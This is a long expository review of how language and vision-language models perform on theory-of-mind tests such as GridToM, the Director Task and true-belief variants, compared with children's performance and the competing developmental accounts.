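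These models are old, and some later ones have solved GridToM's first-order stories in text. Separating the steps still helps explain GPT-4o's true-belief errors when it was given both GridToM's video and text. The text supplied the second step, so the errors probably arose at a later step.

### Acting on what someone else can see

Psychologists use the Director Task to study whether people who know what someone else can see act on that knowledge. A director and a participant sit on opposite sides of a set of objects, at least one of which is hidden from the director. If the director asks for the largest block but can't see the largest one, the participant should pick the largest block they can both see. Picking the hidden block is called an egocentric error. In one study that asked people to reach for objects, about a quarter of adults' reaches were egocentric, compared with about half of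 young children's.

In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave nine multimodal language models twelve such scenes in August 2026. Each scene had three coloured blocks and a partition that hid one from the director. One prompt asked which blocks the director could see. Another gave the director's instruction and asked which block to move. A third asked both questions in that order. The table shows how many of the twelve scenes each model got right.

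| | What the director sees | Which block to move | Which block to move, after the visibility question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| All nine | 71.3% | 12.0% | 59.3% |

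Without step-by-step reasoning, the models made the egocentric error on 77.8% of trials. Zhang and colleagues say that reasoning corrected the error in several models, meaning the third prompt, which made the model consider the director's view before choosing. It did not correct GPT-5.4's error, but that model may have gone wrong before it chose. In the combined prompt, it identified the director's visible blocks in only three scenes, down from ten.

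Poor visual perception doesn't explain these results. When the researchers removed the partition, or moved the director to the model's side of the table, all seven models they retested chose the right block in at least eleven scenes, so the models could compare sizes and follow the instruction. This control resembles a true-belief version, since a model can pass it by picking the largest block in its own view. Adding a fourth block made little difference, so the errors probably don't come from having too much to keep track of.

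The control also exposed an error in the second step. With the director on the model's side, the partition was still on the table but hid nothing. Claude Opus 4.7 described the director's view correctly in only seven scenes, compared with twelve when there was no partition. It seems to have treated any partition as blocking the view.

Prunty and colleagues ran another version of the task in two formats, pictures and typed characters. Accuracy was lower with pictures, but the pattern of failure was the same in both, so much of the difficulty remains when there is no image to misread. Across both formats, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 97% to 37% when the director could not see some of the objects that fitted the description.

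### When the control question changes the answer

When a model correctly reports what the director sees but then makes the wrong choice, it seems to have a skill that it doesn't use. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this interpretation in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, in October 2026. Three of the six authors had also worked on the August study. They rendered 160 scenes in which a partition hid the largest of three or four numbered blocks from the director, and gave each model each prompt five times per scene. The main comparison was between two prompts that ended with "Which number will you move?", only one of which first asked which blocks the director could see.

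The table shows how often each model chose the hidden block, in per cent. In the last column, the prompt also said that the director doesn't know about the blocks out of view and is not referring to them.

| | No visibility question | Visibility question first | Question first, director's knowledge and meaning stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 |
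| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 91.9 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.8 | 82.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 52.5 | 0.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.3 | 78.3 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.9 | 41.8 | 2.5 |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 20.8 | 20.4 | 18.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 | – |

GPT-6 Astra, which received only the prompt with the visibility question, chose the hidden block in 2 of 800 replies.

For the six GPT models in the table, asking about the director's view made egocentric choices 12 to 88 percentage points more common. Without the question, most of these models acted on the director's view. GPT-5.6 Terra picked the largest block the director could see in 91% of replies without the question and in 6% with it. Testing Terra only with the question would therefore wrongly suggest that it knows what the director sees but cannot use that knowledge.

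Guo and colleagues think that after answering the visibility question, which is about the director's view, the model interprets "Which number will *you* move?" as a question about its own view. Several results fit this explanation. Asking how many blocks were on the table had little effect on the GPT models. When the second question was which block the director *meant*, the visibility question raised hidden-block choices by at most 3.6 points. In 318 of Qwen3.8-27B's 334 hidden-block choices, its written reasoning included the fact that the director couldn't see the block. The explanation is probably incomplete, though, because GPT-5.6 Luna still chose the hidden block in 44% of replies and GPT-6 Luna in 63% even when the request was "Which number does the director want you to move?"

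Muse Glimmer-30B failed for a different reason. It correctly reported what the director could see in only 2 of the 163 cases where it chose a hidden block, so most of its errors belong to the second step. The numbers on the blocks also caused errors. When told what the director knew and meant, GPT-5.6 Luna still chose the visible block with the largest number in 44% of replies, apparently because it took "largest" to mean the largest number.

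In August, asking the visibility question first had helped. Guo and colleagues mention differences in labels, scenes and wording, but cannot say which of them reversed the effect. Both studies tested GPT-5.5. With the visibility question first, its score changed little, from 83% correct in August to 80% in October. Without the question, its score rose from 0% to 93%. One likely reason for the rise is that the October models reasoned before answering, while the August result came without step-by-step reasoning. The October prompt also stated explicitly when the director can see a block.

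Belief questions may be less vulnerable to this effect than requests for action, because "Where does yellow think white is?" names yellow, much as "Which block does the director mean?" names the director. Nobody appears to have tested this on matched belief videos. Until someone does, it is still worth asking control questions in a separate session, because the visibility question led three GPT models to choose the hidden block more often even when it was asked in an earlier turn.

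### Still frames in place of video

Most models in these studies received a few stills, not continuous video, and may have failed because the stills left out information they needed. The best available comparison of formats comes from the other half of the August study, which used silent clips, about twenty seconds long, of two moving triangles. In some clips one triangle coaxes or mocks the other, in others one chases the other, and in the rest both drift at random. The models described each clip, and other language models scored the descriptions for how much intention they attributed to the triangles. The clips test whether models attribute intentions, not beliefs, but they also show how models handle sampled frames.

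Zhang and colleagues arranged sixteen frames in a four-by-four grid as a single image. When the frames were unnumbered, none of the nine models attributed the most intention to the coaxing and mocking clips, less to the chases and the least to the random clips. Five models showed this pattern when the researchers numbered the frames. Some models apparently couldn't tell what order to read the frames in without the numbers.

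However, numbering didn't make the models attend to the direction of time. When four models received the frames in reverse order, their average intention score for the coaxing and mocking clips hardly changed, falling from 2.65 to 2.56 on a five-point scale. The score was still 1.96 with a single frame from the middle of the clip, so much of what looked like an interpretation of movement could have come from one picture.

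The researchers also compared these formats with actual video, which only Gemini 2.5 Pro could accept. Scores from 64 separate frames were 88% similar to those from video, and scores from the 16-tile image were 86% similar. Similarity was 80% with 16 separate frames but 69% with 32, and it is hard to see why doubling the frames would make the scores less similar. These differences may be mostly noise, since the comparison used one model and three clips. A score similar to the video score also doesn't mean that the description was correct.

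One late frame is enough to show the state of the green door in GridToM, so losing the order of the frames is a more plausible problem there than having too few of them. A model that loses the order cannot determine which of white's two rooms is outdated. Numbering the seven frames would be an easy way to test this. Frame sampling cannot explain the failures with text, where the order of events is explicit.

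### The control questions a video test needs

For a first-order GridToM pair, the following questions would cover the four steps.

| Step | Control question | Door open | Door closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Which room is white in at the end? | purple | purple |
| Events | Which room did white enter first? | red | red |
| Events | Is the green door open or closed when white leaves the red room? | open | closed |
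| Access | Could yellow see white go to the purple room? | yes | no |
| Belief | The belief question, after a sentence stating what yellow saw | purple | red |
| Question | The belief question in other words: "Where does yellow think white is?" | purple | red |

Researchers should also tell the model GridToM's rule about open doors. Adding a few videos in which white never leaves the red room would reveal whether a model says "yes" to the access question whenever the door is open.

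If a model answers the first four questions correctly in both versions but gets the belief question wrong, it probably did not misread the scene. If rewording the belief question then corrects the answer, the original wording caused the error. If the answer stays wrong however the question is worded, and even when the prompt states what yellow saw, it is fair to call the error a failure of belief reasoning.

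An answer that becomes right only when the prompt states what yellow saw is harder to classify. The model can work out what yellow saw when asked, and can infer a belief from it, but doesn't combine the two steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* when they asked 103 models how a string of characters would look to someone facing them. Models did well on theory of mind alone and better than chance on mental rotation alone, but most scored below chance when they needed both.

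Without these questions, nobody can tell which step caused GridToM's video-only failures. But keeping only the pairs that pass them would shrink the sample. If a model passed each of the first four questions in 80% of pairs, independently, only about 205 of the 500 test pairs would remain, and those would probably be the easier ones to read. Researchers should therefore report the belief score both for all pairs and for the pairs that pass.

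## Why would a model pass the false-belief version and fail the true-belief one?

With video and text together, GPT-4o answered every first-order false-belief question in GridToM correctly but only about one in sixteen of the true-belief ones. Li and colleagues attribute this gap to patterns the models learned from false-belief tests. In familiar stories such as Maxi's and Sally's, the right answer is the object's original location. A model trained on many such stories may give that answer to any similar story and overlook the open door that makes the true-belief version different.

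Li and colleagues inferred this from the scores and did not test it. They point out that some models still fail the true-belief version when given only the text, so the error can arise without images. That doesn't show that familiar stories cause it. Other researchers have looked for the cause in written stories, where they can change one phrase at a time.

### Stories that only look familiar

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) took two of Kosinski's stories that GPT-3.5 had passed and altered them so that the character should no longer be mistaken. One is the story of Sam and the bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is out. The table gives the probability that GPT-3.5 assigned to the false-belief answer ("chocolate" or "basket"), which is right only in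 the original stories.

| Story | Version | False-belief answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bag | original | 99% |
| Bag | the bag is transparent | 95% |
| Bag | Sam cannot read | 98% |
| Bag | a friend has told Sam it holds popcorn, and she believes the friend | 97% |
| Bag | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| Cat | original | 98% |
| Cat | both containers are transparent | 94% |
| Cat | the cat is *on* the containers, not in them | 97% |
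| Cat | Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% |
| Cat | the question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

The last row is the best evidence for a learned pattern. Mark moved the cat himself, so the question doesn't require working out what he could see. Ullman reasoned that a model that had learned that people look where the object isn't would give the same answer for both men, and GPT-3.5 did. The result was less clear for where Mark would *look*, with a probability of 54% for the basket and 43% for the box.

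Ullman's tests used only a handful of stories and one model, GPT-3.5, which has long been superseded. Some of the wording also favours the wrong answer. Even after Mark's phone call, the story still says that John "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away". Small changes to the prompt could also change the result. Ullman first reported that GPT-3.5 favoured the wrong answer when the prompt about the transparent bag was "She loves eating", but traced this mistake in the report to an extra space in the prompt. Without the space, the model favoured popcorn, the right answer.

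Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, later noted that people also do worse on such altered stories, although models do much worse than people. They added that every detail in a written story seems relevant. If Sam can see the popcorn, a reader may wonder why the writer mentions that she reads the label, and conclude that the label matters.

Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, measured how much a familiar plot helps. GPT-4 and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 both scored 100% on five-event stories with the exact Sally-Anne plot. On randomly generated stories of the same length, GPT-4 scored 75% and DeepSeek R1 scored 87%.

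In the longer stories, Bob and Alice meet, Bob sees Alice move to a second place, and she later moves to a third without his knowledge. Bob should think she is in the second place. Apart from replies that gave no answer, the models' most common error was to name the place where they first met. A model that makes this error has ignored a move that Bob saw, which GPT-4o also appears to do in GridToM's true-belief version.

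### What restores the right answer

*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2025) examines where models go wrong in the transparent-container story. Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. The researchers added phrases that spelled out inferences the model might be failing to make. They used 14 such stories and sampled each model's answer to each version 20 times.

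| What the story says | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| She looks at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| ...and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| ...and recognises what the label says | – | 27% |
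| ...and visualises what is inside | – | 56% |

Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 20% means the models usually chose the label. Explaining transparency made no difference. Adding that Anna looked at the container helped somewhat, but only adding that she recognised the contents brought GPT-4 close to a perfect score. The last two rows are controls, and they suggest that the extra sentence and the mention of a mental state account for only part of the gain.

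Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, attribute this to a gap in world knowledge rather than a failure to represent beliefs, since a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. But the version in which anyone can see inside supplied that knowledge, and GPT-4's score didn't change. GPT-4 seems to have had trouble inferring what Anna came to know from what she could see, which is largely what a true-belief test measures. The phrase that worked also reveals most of the answer, because someone who recognises ice cream knows that it is ice cream.

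In the study, one clause raised GPT-4 from 20% to 90%. This rules out the simplest form of the learned-pattern explanation, in which resemblance to a familiar story alone determines the answer. GPT-4 more likely had a strong default answer that a sufficiently explicit statement could override.

GridToM's text may fall short of that. The true-belief version says that yellow "sees the white agent go into the red room", but for the later move it says only that yellow "can see everything happening outside the green room", so the model has to infer that yellow saw that move. The second statement resembles "anyone can see inside", which did not help GPT-4.

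### "Thinks" and "goes to get"

Two studies from 2026 used the same set of 192 short stories, in which one character puts an object somewhere and another character moves it. There are 12 basic stories with 16 versions each. The first character is either present or absent during the move, and the final sentence has the form "John thinks the book is in the..." or "John goes to get the book from the...". The order in which the story mentions the two places also varies, so a model gains no advantage by always choosing the place mentioned first or most recently. The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two places as the next word.

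Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested 17 models with public weights in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*. Larger models did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones. The verb "thinks" also raised accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true ones. The table shows results for the four sizes of OLMo 2, whose training data are public, at the end of pre-training (the stage in which a model learns to predict text). Each figure is based on 48 stories.

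| Parameters | "Thinks": FB | "Thinks": TB | "Goes": FB | "Goes": TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 29% | 75% | 25% | 77% |
| 7 billion | 56% | 69% | 4% | 100% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 19% | 54% | 90% |
| 32 billion | 98% | 35% | 83% | 75% |

When the test is worded with "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model passes the false-belief stories and fails the true-belief ones, much like GPT-4o on GridToM. It gets 90% of the true-belief stories right when "goes to get" replaces "thinks".

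These scores also show how much a model's answers depend on what the character saw. Adding the two accuracies and subtracting 100 gives the difference, in percentage points, between how often the model picks the first location when the character missed the move and when the character saw it. For the largest model, the difference is 33 points with "thinks" and 58 with "goes". It would be zero for a model that answered from the familiar plot alone. The largest model does take into account what the character saw, but "thinks" also makes it more likely to pick the first location, and with that wording it usually does so even in the true-belief stories.

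The bias toward attributing false beliefs may come from ordinary English. Someone who says "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" often doubts that Bo went, because a speaker who was sure would say "knows". A model trained on many such sentences could learn to associate "thinks" with being wrong. Some psychologists similarly attribute children's errors to what a question about belief seems to imply.

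Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, found the same effect of "thinks" in people. They compared 613 people, who each read one of the stories, with 41 models whose weights are public. The effect in people was close to the median for the models. But people responded much more than the models did to what the character had seen. People were right 82.7% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the best models and 56.4% for the average model. Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether the character was present for the move.

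Trott and colleagues also report that larger models are more accurate overall. This is compatible with the decline on true beliefs because overall accuracy averages the two versions, so gains on false beliefs can outweigh losses on true ones. The two studies share their stories and some of their models, so neither should count as independent confirmation of the other.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues then tested whether they could locate the verb's effect inside a model. They computed the average difference between a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's activations on "thinks" sentences and on "goes" sentences. Subtracting this difference while the model ran raised its accuracy on true beliefs, and adding it to "goes" sentences raised its accuracy on false ones. This is good evidence that the phrasing influences the answer, at least in this model, but the difference may reflect features of the two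 sentences besides the idea of belief.

The BigToM results for text-davinci-003 are consistent with the same explanation. The model's errors switched direction when the question was about action instead of belief, although the sentence stating the protagonist's original belief also affected the results.

None of this proves that exposure to false-belief stories creates the bias. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched OLMo 2's training data and found none of the 192 stories, but the data could still contain others with the same plot. They suggest training a model on text with such stories removed, which would test the explanation directly.

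### Does reasoning before answering help?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested several of them on 14 new items based on Ullman's alterations, in case the originals were in the training data. Claude's published scores average 71% of the available marks with reasoning on and 50% with it off.

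The remaining failures were concentrated in stories where an object moves between transparent containers or sits on top of things. Only GPT-5 earned any marks on these, and only half marks on the transparent containers. In one story, someone moves a flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase while its owner is out. In its reasoning, Claude labelled this a "classic false belief task" and concluded that the owner would look on the chest. A model's own account can hardly come closer to direct evidence of a learned pattern, although such accounts don't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

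de Haan and colleagues suggest instead that the alteration is trivial only to someone who can picture the scene. Yet the same models mostly succeeded with a transparent container that had a misleading label, so they could use transparency in some stories. The question may also be less clear than it looks. The owner could reasonably expect the flower to be on the chest until he has looked around the room.

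Whether reasoning makes models more robust depends on the version of the test. De Haan and colleagues reprint results that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025 on a reworded version of ToMi, the set of stories about moved objects. The last column uses the same calculation as above, which assumes that models chose between the two locations.

| | FB | TB | FB + TB − 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 19 |
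| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 28 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 | 29 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 28 |
| o1, low effort | 98.5 | 37.0 | 35.5 |
| o1, medium effort | 96.0 | 45.5 | 41.5 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 46 |

With more reasoning, o3-mini's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 99.5% on false-belief questions but fell by the same amount on true-belief ones. It gave the first-location answer more often but got no better at telling the two versions apart. OpenAI's larger o1 did improve with more reasoning, though it still got about half of the true-belief questions wrong.

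The learned-pattern explanation doesn't easily fit GPT-4o's results. On these stories, GPT-4o did better on true beliefs than on false ones, but on GridToM's text it did the reverse, as did Llama 3.3. Neither model can have a fixed habit of giving the first-location answer, so whether they give it must depend on something about the test. The verb in the question may be one factor, because ToMi's basic question is where a character will *look*, while GridToM's is what yellow *believes*. But the two tests differ in many other ways.

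### Which explanation fits GridToM?

GPT-4o's first-location answers depend on GridToM's text, since with video alone it mostly gave the reality answer. If a learned pattern is responsible, GPT-4o must recognise it in words but not in a silent video of moving triangles, which is plausible for a pattern learned from written stories. But training on such stories doesn't always lead to the error. Doubao-1.5-Pro was presumably trained on them too, and it answered both versions perfectly from the text.

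A model could also fail because it doesn't realise that an open door gives yellow access. This is plausible for video alone, since none of the five models responded reliably to the door. It explains the failures with text less well, because the text states what yellow can see. Those failures could still come from the gap Pi and colleagues found between being able to see something and having noticed it.

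The question's wording cannot cause the failure by itself, because GPT-4o was given the same question with video alone. The wording could still lead the model to answer with the first location once the text has made that location prominent.

Relying on the text more than the video doesn't explain the error, because the text contains everything needed for the right answer. GPT-4o probably did rely mainly on the text, since its scores with video and text are close to its scores with text alone. Qwen2-VL doesn't fit this explanation at all, because it gave the first-location answer far more often with video and text together than with either one alone.

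It seems most likely to me that models learn from text to favour the first location by default, that the word "believe" strengthens this default, and that GridToM's description of yellow's access is too weak to override it in most models. The text studies support each part separately, but nobody appears to have tested the combination on GridToM.

### What nobody has tested on video

It is well established that, with written stories, many models pass the false-belief version and fail the true-belief one, and that small changes in wording can affect how well they do on one version relative to the other. The only scores for video are GridToM's, which come from a single wording of the question. Three changes to the test would help distinguish between the explanations.

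- **Change the verb.** Researchers could replace the belief question with "Which room will yellow go to in order to find white?" If "believe" is pushing models towards the first location, true-belief accuracy should rise and false-belief accuracy may fall.
- **State what yellow saw.** The true-belief text could add that yellow watches white enter the purple room. If models then succeed, the trouble lay in getting from access to knowledge.
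- **Add a second move.** On a map with a fourth room, white could move once while yellow's door is open and again after yellow has closed it. The right answer would be the middle one of white's three rooms. The first-location answer and the reality answer would both be wrong, so a single video could distinguish them from the correct answer.

Researchers should run the first and third changes with video alone as well as with text. If, in the video-only version of the third test, a model detects the open door and both moves but still names white's first room, that would be the first good sign that the bias found in written stories extends to video.

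## Why do children also fail true-belief tests, and what does that mean for the method?

Many children aged about four to eight also pass the false-belief version and fail the true-belief one. Psychologists disagree about whether these children understand belief at all. If they don't, a child can pass the classic false-belief test by following a simpler rule, and a multimodal language model might do the same.

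### The U-shaped curve

Three-year-olds usually pass the true-belief version and fail the false-belief one. From about four, many children begin to fail the true-belief version while passing the other. In the true-belief version, they see the protagonist watch the object move to the second box, yet they say she will look in the first. According to Schidelko and Rakoczy, children consistently pass both versions only from around eight to ten. True-belief accuracy therefore follows a U shape with age.

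Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy (2017) found one of the steepest curves. *Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind* (Fabricius, Gonzales and colleagues, 2021) lists their results by age.

| Age group | Children | TB answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 67% |
| 3½ | 11 | 64% |
| 4 | 14 | 21% |
| 5 | 9 | 22% |
| 6 | 13 | 15% |
| 8 | 10 | 40% |
| 10 | 12 | 83% |

These groups are small, and the drop is usually less dramatic. Fabricius and colleagues pooled 76 groups and test conditions from 19 publications, covering 1,324 children. Average true-belief accuracy was 87% at age three, 76% at four, 53% at five and 71% from six upwards. Children also don't all go through the dip at the same time. In *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks…*, Schidelko, Huemer and colleagues (2022) gave 88 children aged three to six two false-belief stories and two true-belief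 stories. Of the 50 who got both false-belief stories right, 27 got at least one true-belief story wrong and the other 23 made no mistakes.

### Perceptual access reasoning, step by step

Fabricius and colleagues think that most four- and five-year-olds have no concept of belief and use two rules instead:

1. Someone who has perceptual access to a thing knows about it, and someone who lacks access does not.
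2. Someone who knows acts correctly, and someone who does not know acts incorrectly.

Under the first rule, a person knows something only while she stays in the situation where she perceived it, so a child using this rule, unlike an adult, does not expect someone who has left and come back to remember it. Under the second, a person who doesn't know something always gets it wrong. An adult would expect someone who doesn't know which of two boxes holds a toy to guess, and to be right half the time.

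When Maxi returns in the false-belief story, a child using the rules considers only the current scene. The child reasons that Maxi can't see the chocolate in the green cupboard, so he doesn't know it is there and will look in the wrong place. There are only two cupboards, so the wrong place must be the red one. The child says "red" and passes without considering where Maxi put the chocolate or what he remembers.

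In the true-belief version that Hedger and Fabricius describe, Maxi watches the move, leaves and comes back. His return makes this a new situation, and the child reasons as before that Maxi can't see the chocolate, so he doesn't know where it is and will get it wrong. The child therefore says "red" again and fails the test.

If Maxi stays in the kitchen after watching the move, the same child should pass. During the move the child concluded that Maxi sees and knows, and nothing has happened since to prompt a new judgement. Maxi does lose sight of the chocolate when the cupboard closes, but Fabricius and colleagues argue that it would make no sense for children to start their reasoning again after every momentary break. Schidelko and Rakoczy object that this leaves the account vague, because it does not specify whether a turn of the head, or even a blink, counts as an interruption.

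Adding a third cupboard helps distinguish children who understand belief from those who use the rules. Suppose Maxi puts the chocolate in cupboard A, watches his mother move it to B, and leaves. She then moves it to C. Maxi believes it is in B. A child using the rules can work out that he will not look in C, but the rules give no reason to choose B over A, because both are wrong.

### How well the rules fit the evidence

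Some results are hard to explain in any other way. In one test, the experimenter shows a child that a bag of M&Ms contains a pencil, replaces the pencil with real M&Ms, and asks what a newcomer who hasn't looked inside will think is in the bag. Five-year-olds tend to say a pencil. The newcomer has no reason to think so, but if children assume she will be wrong because she can't see the sweets, a pencil is the only wrong answer available. Fabricius and colleagues also found that when a protagonist had no belief about an object's location and could only guess, most children expected her to guess wrong.

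The pooled true-belief studies are also consistent with this explanation. When children heard an ordinary question with no reminder of what the protagonist had seen, their estimated accuracy was 94% if she stayed or left without returning, and 78% if she left and returned. However, only five groups saw the version in which she returned. When the experimenter reminded children just before the question that the protagonist had seen the move, nearly all answered correctly.

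In a 2004 study, about 85% of five-year-olds passed a true-belief test in which the protagonist stayed, but only 25% passed when the question was where he would look *first*. Fabricius and colleagues suggest that this word implies the first search will fail and so prompts children to use the two rules. The children in the steep curve above also heard "first", in German, although the published English version of the question omits it. Their protagonist also stayed in the scene throughout, so the two rules alone would have given the right answer, and the account can explain the drop only through the effect of "first".

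The evidence from tests with a third location is more mixed. In a 2003 experiment by Perner and Horn, 90% of the four-and-a-half-year-olds who avoided the object's real location chose the believed one, as if they understood belief. Fabricius and colleagues ran seven more studies with small changes to the procedure. Across all the studies, the figure for tests with moved objects was 64%, and it ranged from 7% to 100%. They argue that children who had no basis for choosing between the two wrong places chose whichever stood out.

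But 7% looks nothing like the result of an arbitrary choice. Most of the variation follows the order of the moves. When the object went first to the believed location, 90% chose that location, compared with only 39% when the object went first to the irrelevant one. Fabricius and colleagues acknowledge that many of the children may have named the place where the object had been first, perhaps because the question again asked where the protagonist would look first. That is still a failure to track the protagonist's belief, but not one the rules predict.

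A third option also gives children more to remember. Pesch, Semenov and Carlson (2020) tested 85 four- and five-year-olds in *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind*. The children did worse on tests with added options than on the standard false-belief test, and those with better working memory scored higher on one of the three-option tests.

Five-year-olds also do not all reason alike. Fabricius and colleagues gave forty of them a standard two-location test, which 78% passed, and three tests with a third option. On all three of these, only a third of the children chose the option that matched the character's belief. Twelve children answered every question as if they understood belief, and nine answered as perceptual access reasoning predicts throughout. The other nineteen followed one rule or the other inconsistently.

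Fabricius and colleagues accept that other explanations could account for any single study, and base their argument on the overall pattern across studies. In a 2022 reply to his critics in Monograph Matters, Fabricius observed that these other explanations generally attribute children's failures to greater demands in the tests.

### A question with an obvious answer

Hannes Rakoczy and his colleagues accept that children fail true-belief tests. They think children have a concept of belief from about age four but are confused when an adult asks them something so obvious. They call this a pragmatic account, because pragmatics is the study of how people work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words.

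In a true-belief story, the child, the experimenter and the protagonist all watch the object move. The experimenter then asks where the protagonist thinks it is. The experimenter plainly knows the answer already, and young children find such test questions hard to interpret. The answer also seems too easy to be worth testing, and people seldom ask what someone believes unless that person might be mistaken. A child who notices all this may conclude that she has missed something, look for a way the protagonist could be wrong, and choose the object's original location.

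Three-year-olds escape the confusion because they take the question literally. In a false-belief story the question makes sense, because the protagonist really is mistaken.

Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020), in *Why Do Young Children Look so Smart…*, gave true-belief tests to four- to seven-year-olds. The children had no difficulty when the test used no words, or when the experimenter first admitted that the question was easy, calling it "a baby question". Pesch and colleagues report that children also did much better when the true-belief test came before the false-belief test rather than after it.

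Schidelko, Huemer and colleagues asked an equally trivial question that was not about anyone's mind. A coloured sign at a crossroads showed where a vehicle was. In the true version, the sign changed when the vehicle moved, and the experimenter asked what the sign showed. Of 87 children, 82 answered correctly, while only 47 got both true-belief stories right. This fits the pragmatic account well, but it is weak evidence against perceptual access reasoning, because a child who uses rules about seeing and knowing has no reason to apply them to a sign. Half the children also had to confirm, before the protagonist came back and they answered the belief question, that she had seen the object move. This made no difference to their answers.

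The pragmatic account has more trouble explaining why older children pass true-belief tests again. If children become confused because they are growing more sensitive to what speakers mean, further growth in that sensitivity should eventually end the confusion. Schidelko, Proft and Rakoczy (2022), in *How do children overcome their pragmatic performance problems in the true belief task?*, tested this in three studies of six- to ten-year-olds. In the first, children who were better at following beliefs about beliefs did better on true-belief tests. The other two studies did not reproduce this link, and in none of the three did children's understanding of indirect speech explain their scores. Perceptual access reasoning offers a simpler explanation of the recovery, which is that children finally acquire the concept of belief. But this would mean that the eight-year-olds who scored 40% in the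 table above were acquiring it rather late.

### The 2025 experiment

Schidelko and Rakoczy tested the two accounts against each other. They showed animated clips over a video call to 165 children aged four to seven while an experimenter narrated. Each child saw a standard false-belief story, then two true-belief stories in which a cat watches a flower move from one box to another.

The researchers independently varied how much the story encouraged perceptual access reasoning and how odd the question seemed. To encourage perceptual access reasoning, they had the cat leave after the move and then return, gave no reminder that it had seen the move, and asked where it would look "first". To discourage it, they had the cat stay after the move, reminded the child that the cat had seen it, and left out "first". To make the question less odd, they added a cow that missed the move and asked about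 both animals. The table shows how often the 117 children who had passed the opening false-belief story answered correctly about the cat.

| | Cat alone | Cat and a mistaken cow |
|---|---|---|
| Cat leaves and returns, no reminder, "first" | 20%, below chance | above chance |
| Cat stays, reminder, no "first" | above chance | above chance |

Each change helped, and the children's age made no reliable difference. This result does not favour either side, because the changes meant to discourage perceptual access reasoning were made together and, as Schidelko and Rakoczy point out, removing "first" also makes the question less confusing.

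The top right cell is the informative one because it combines a cat that leaves and returns with a cow that is mistaken. A child who goes by the flower's real location will be right about the cat but wrong about the cow. A child who uses perceptual access reasoning will expect both animals to get the location wrong, since neither can see the flower at the end, and so will be right only about the cow. On Rakoczy's view, a child needs a concept of belief to get both right.

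Children answered both questions correctly well more often than the 25% expected from guessing. In the only published table of individual answers, 34 of 41 children were right about both animals in the first story and 28 in the second. The caption gives the full sample of 165, so it is unclear whether the table covers this cell, the one below it or both.

Perceptual access reasoning may still be defensible. The account holds that reminding children that the protagonist saw the move stops them from applying the rules afresh. A cow that misses the move could serve as such a reminder, because it draws attention to the fact that the cat saw it. The child could then reason that the animal that saw the move will be right and the other will be wrong. This would preserve the account but make it harder to test.

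### The 2026 reanalysis and reply

Fabricius defended his account in 2026 with a different objection. *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development* quotes him as saying that the average in the crucial condition was above chance only because the sample included older children who already understood belief. In the public data, the seven-and-a-half-year-olds averaged 0.90, as the pragmatic account predicts, while the four-and-a-half-year-olds averaged 0.55, which did not differ from chance.

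Rakoczy and Schidelko replied in October 2026 that he had analysed the wrong children. The puzzle is why children who pass false-belief tests fail true-belief ones, but his averages included children who had failed the opening false-belief story, most of them young. Among the children who had passed it, every age group answered correctly at least 75% of the time. Rakoczy and Schidelko also conceded that their analysis of this condition was formally exploratory, because they had not explained its importance when they preregistered the study.

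The reply seems right about whom to include. Perceptual access reasoning is supposed to explain how children pass the false-belief story, so the children who use it should be among those who passed. But both sides rely on very few children. With 165 children spread evenly over four conditions and four age groups, about ten four-year-olds saw the crucial stories, and fewer remain after excluding those who failed the opening story. An average of 0.55 over ten children and two stories is compatible with a true rate from about a third to three-quarters, and a score of 75% from six or seven children is no more precise.

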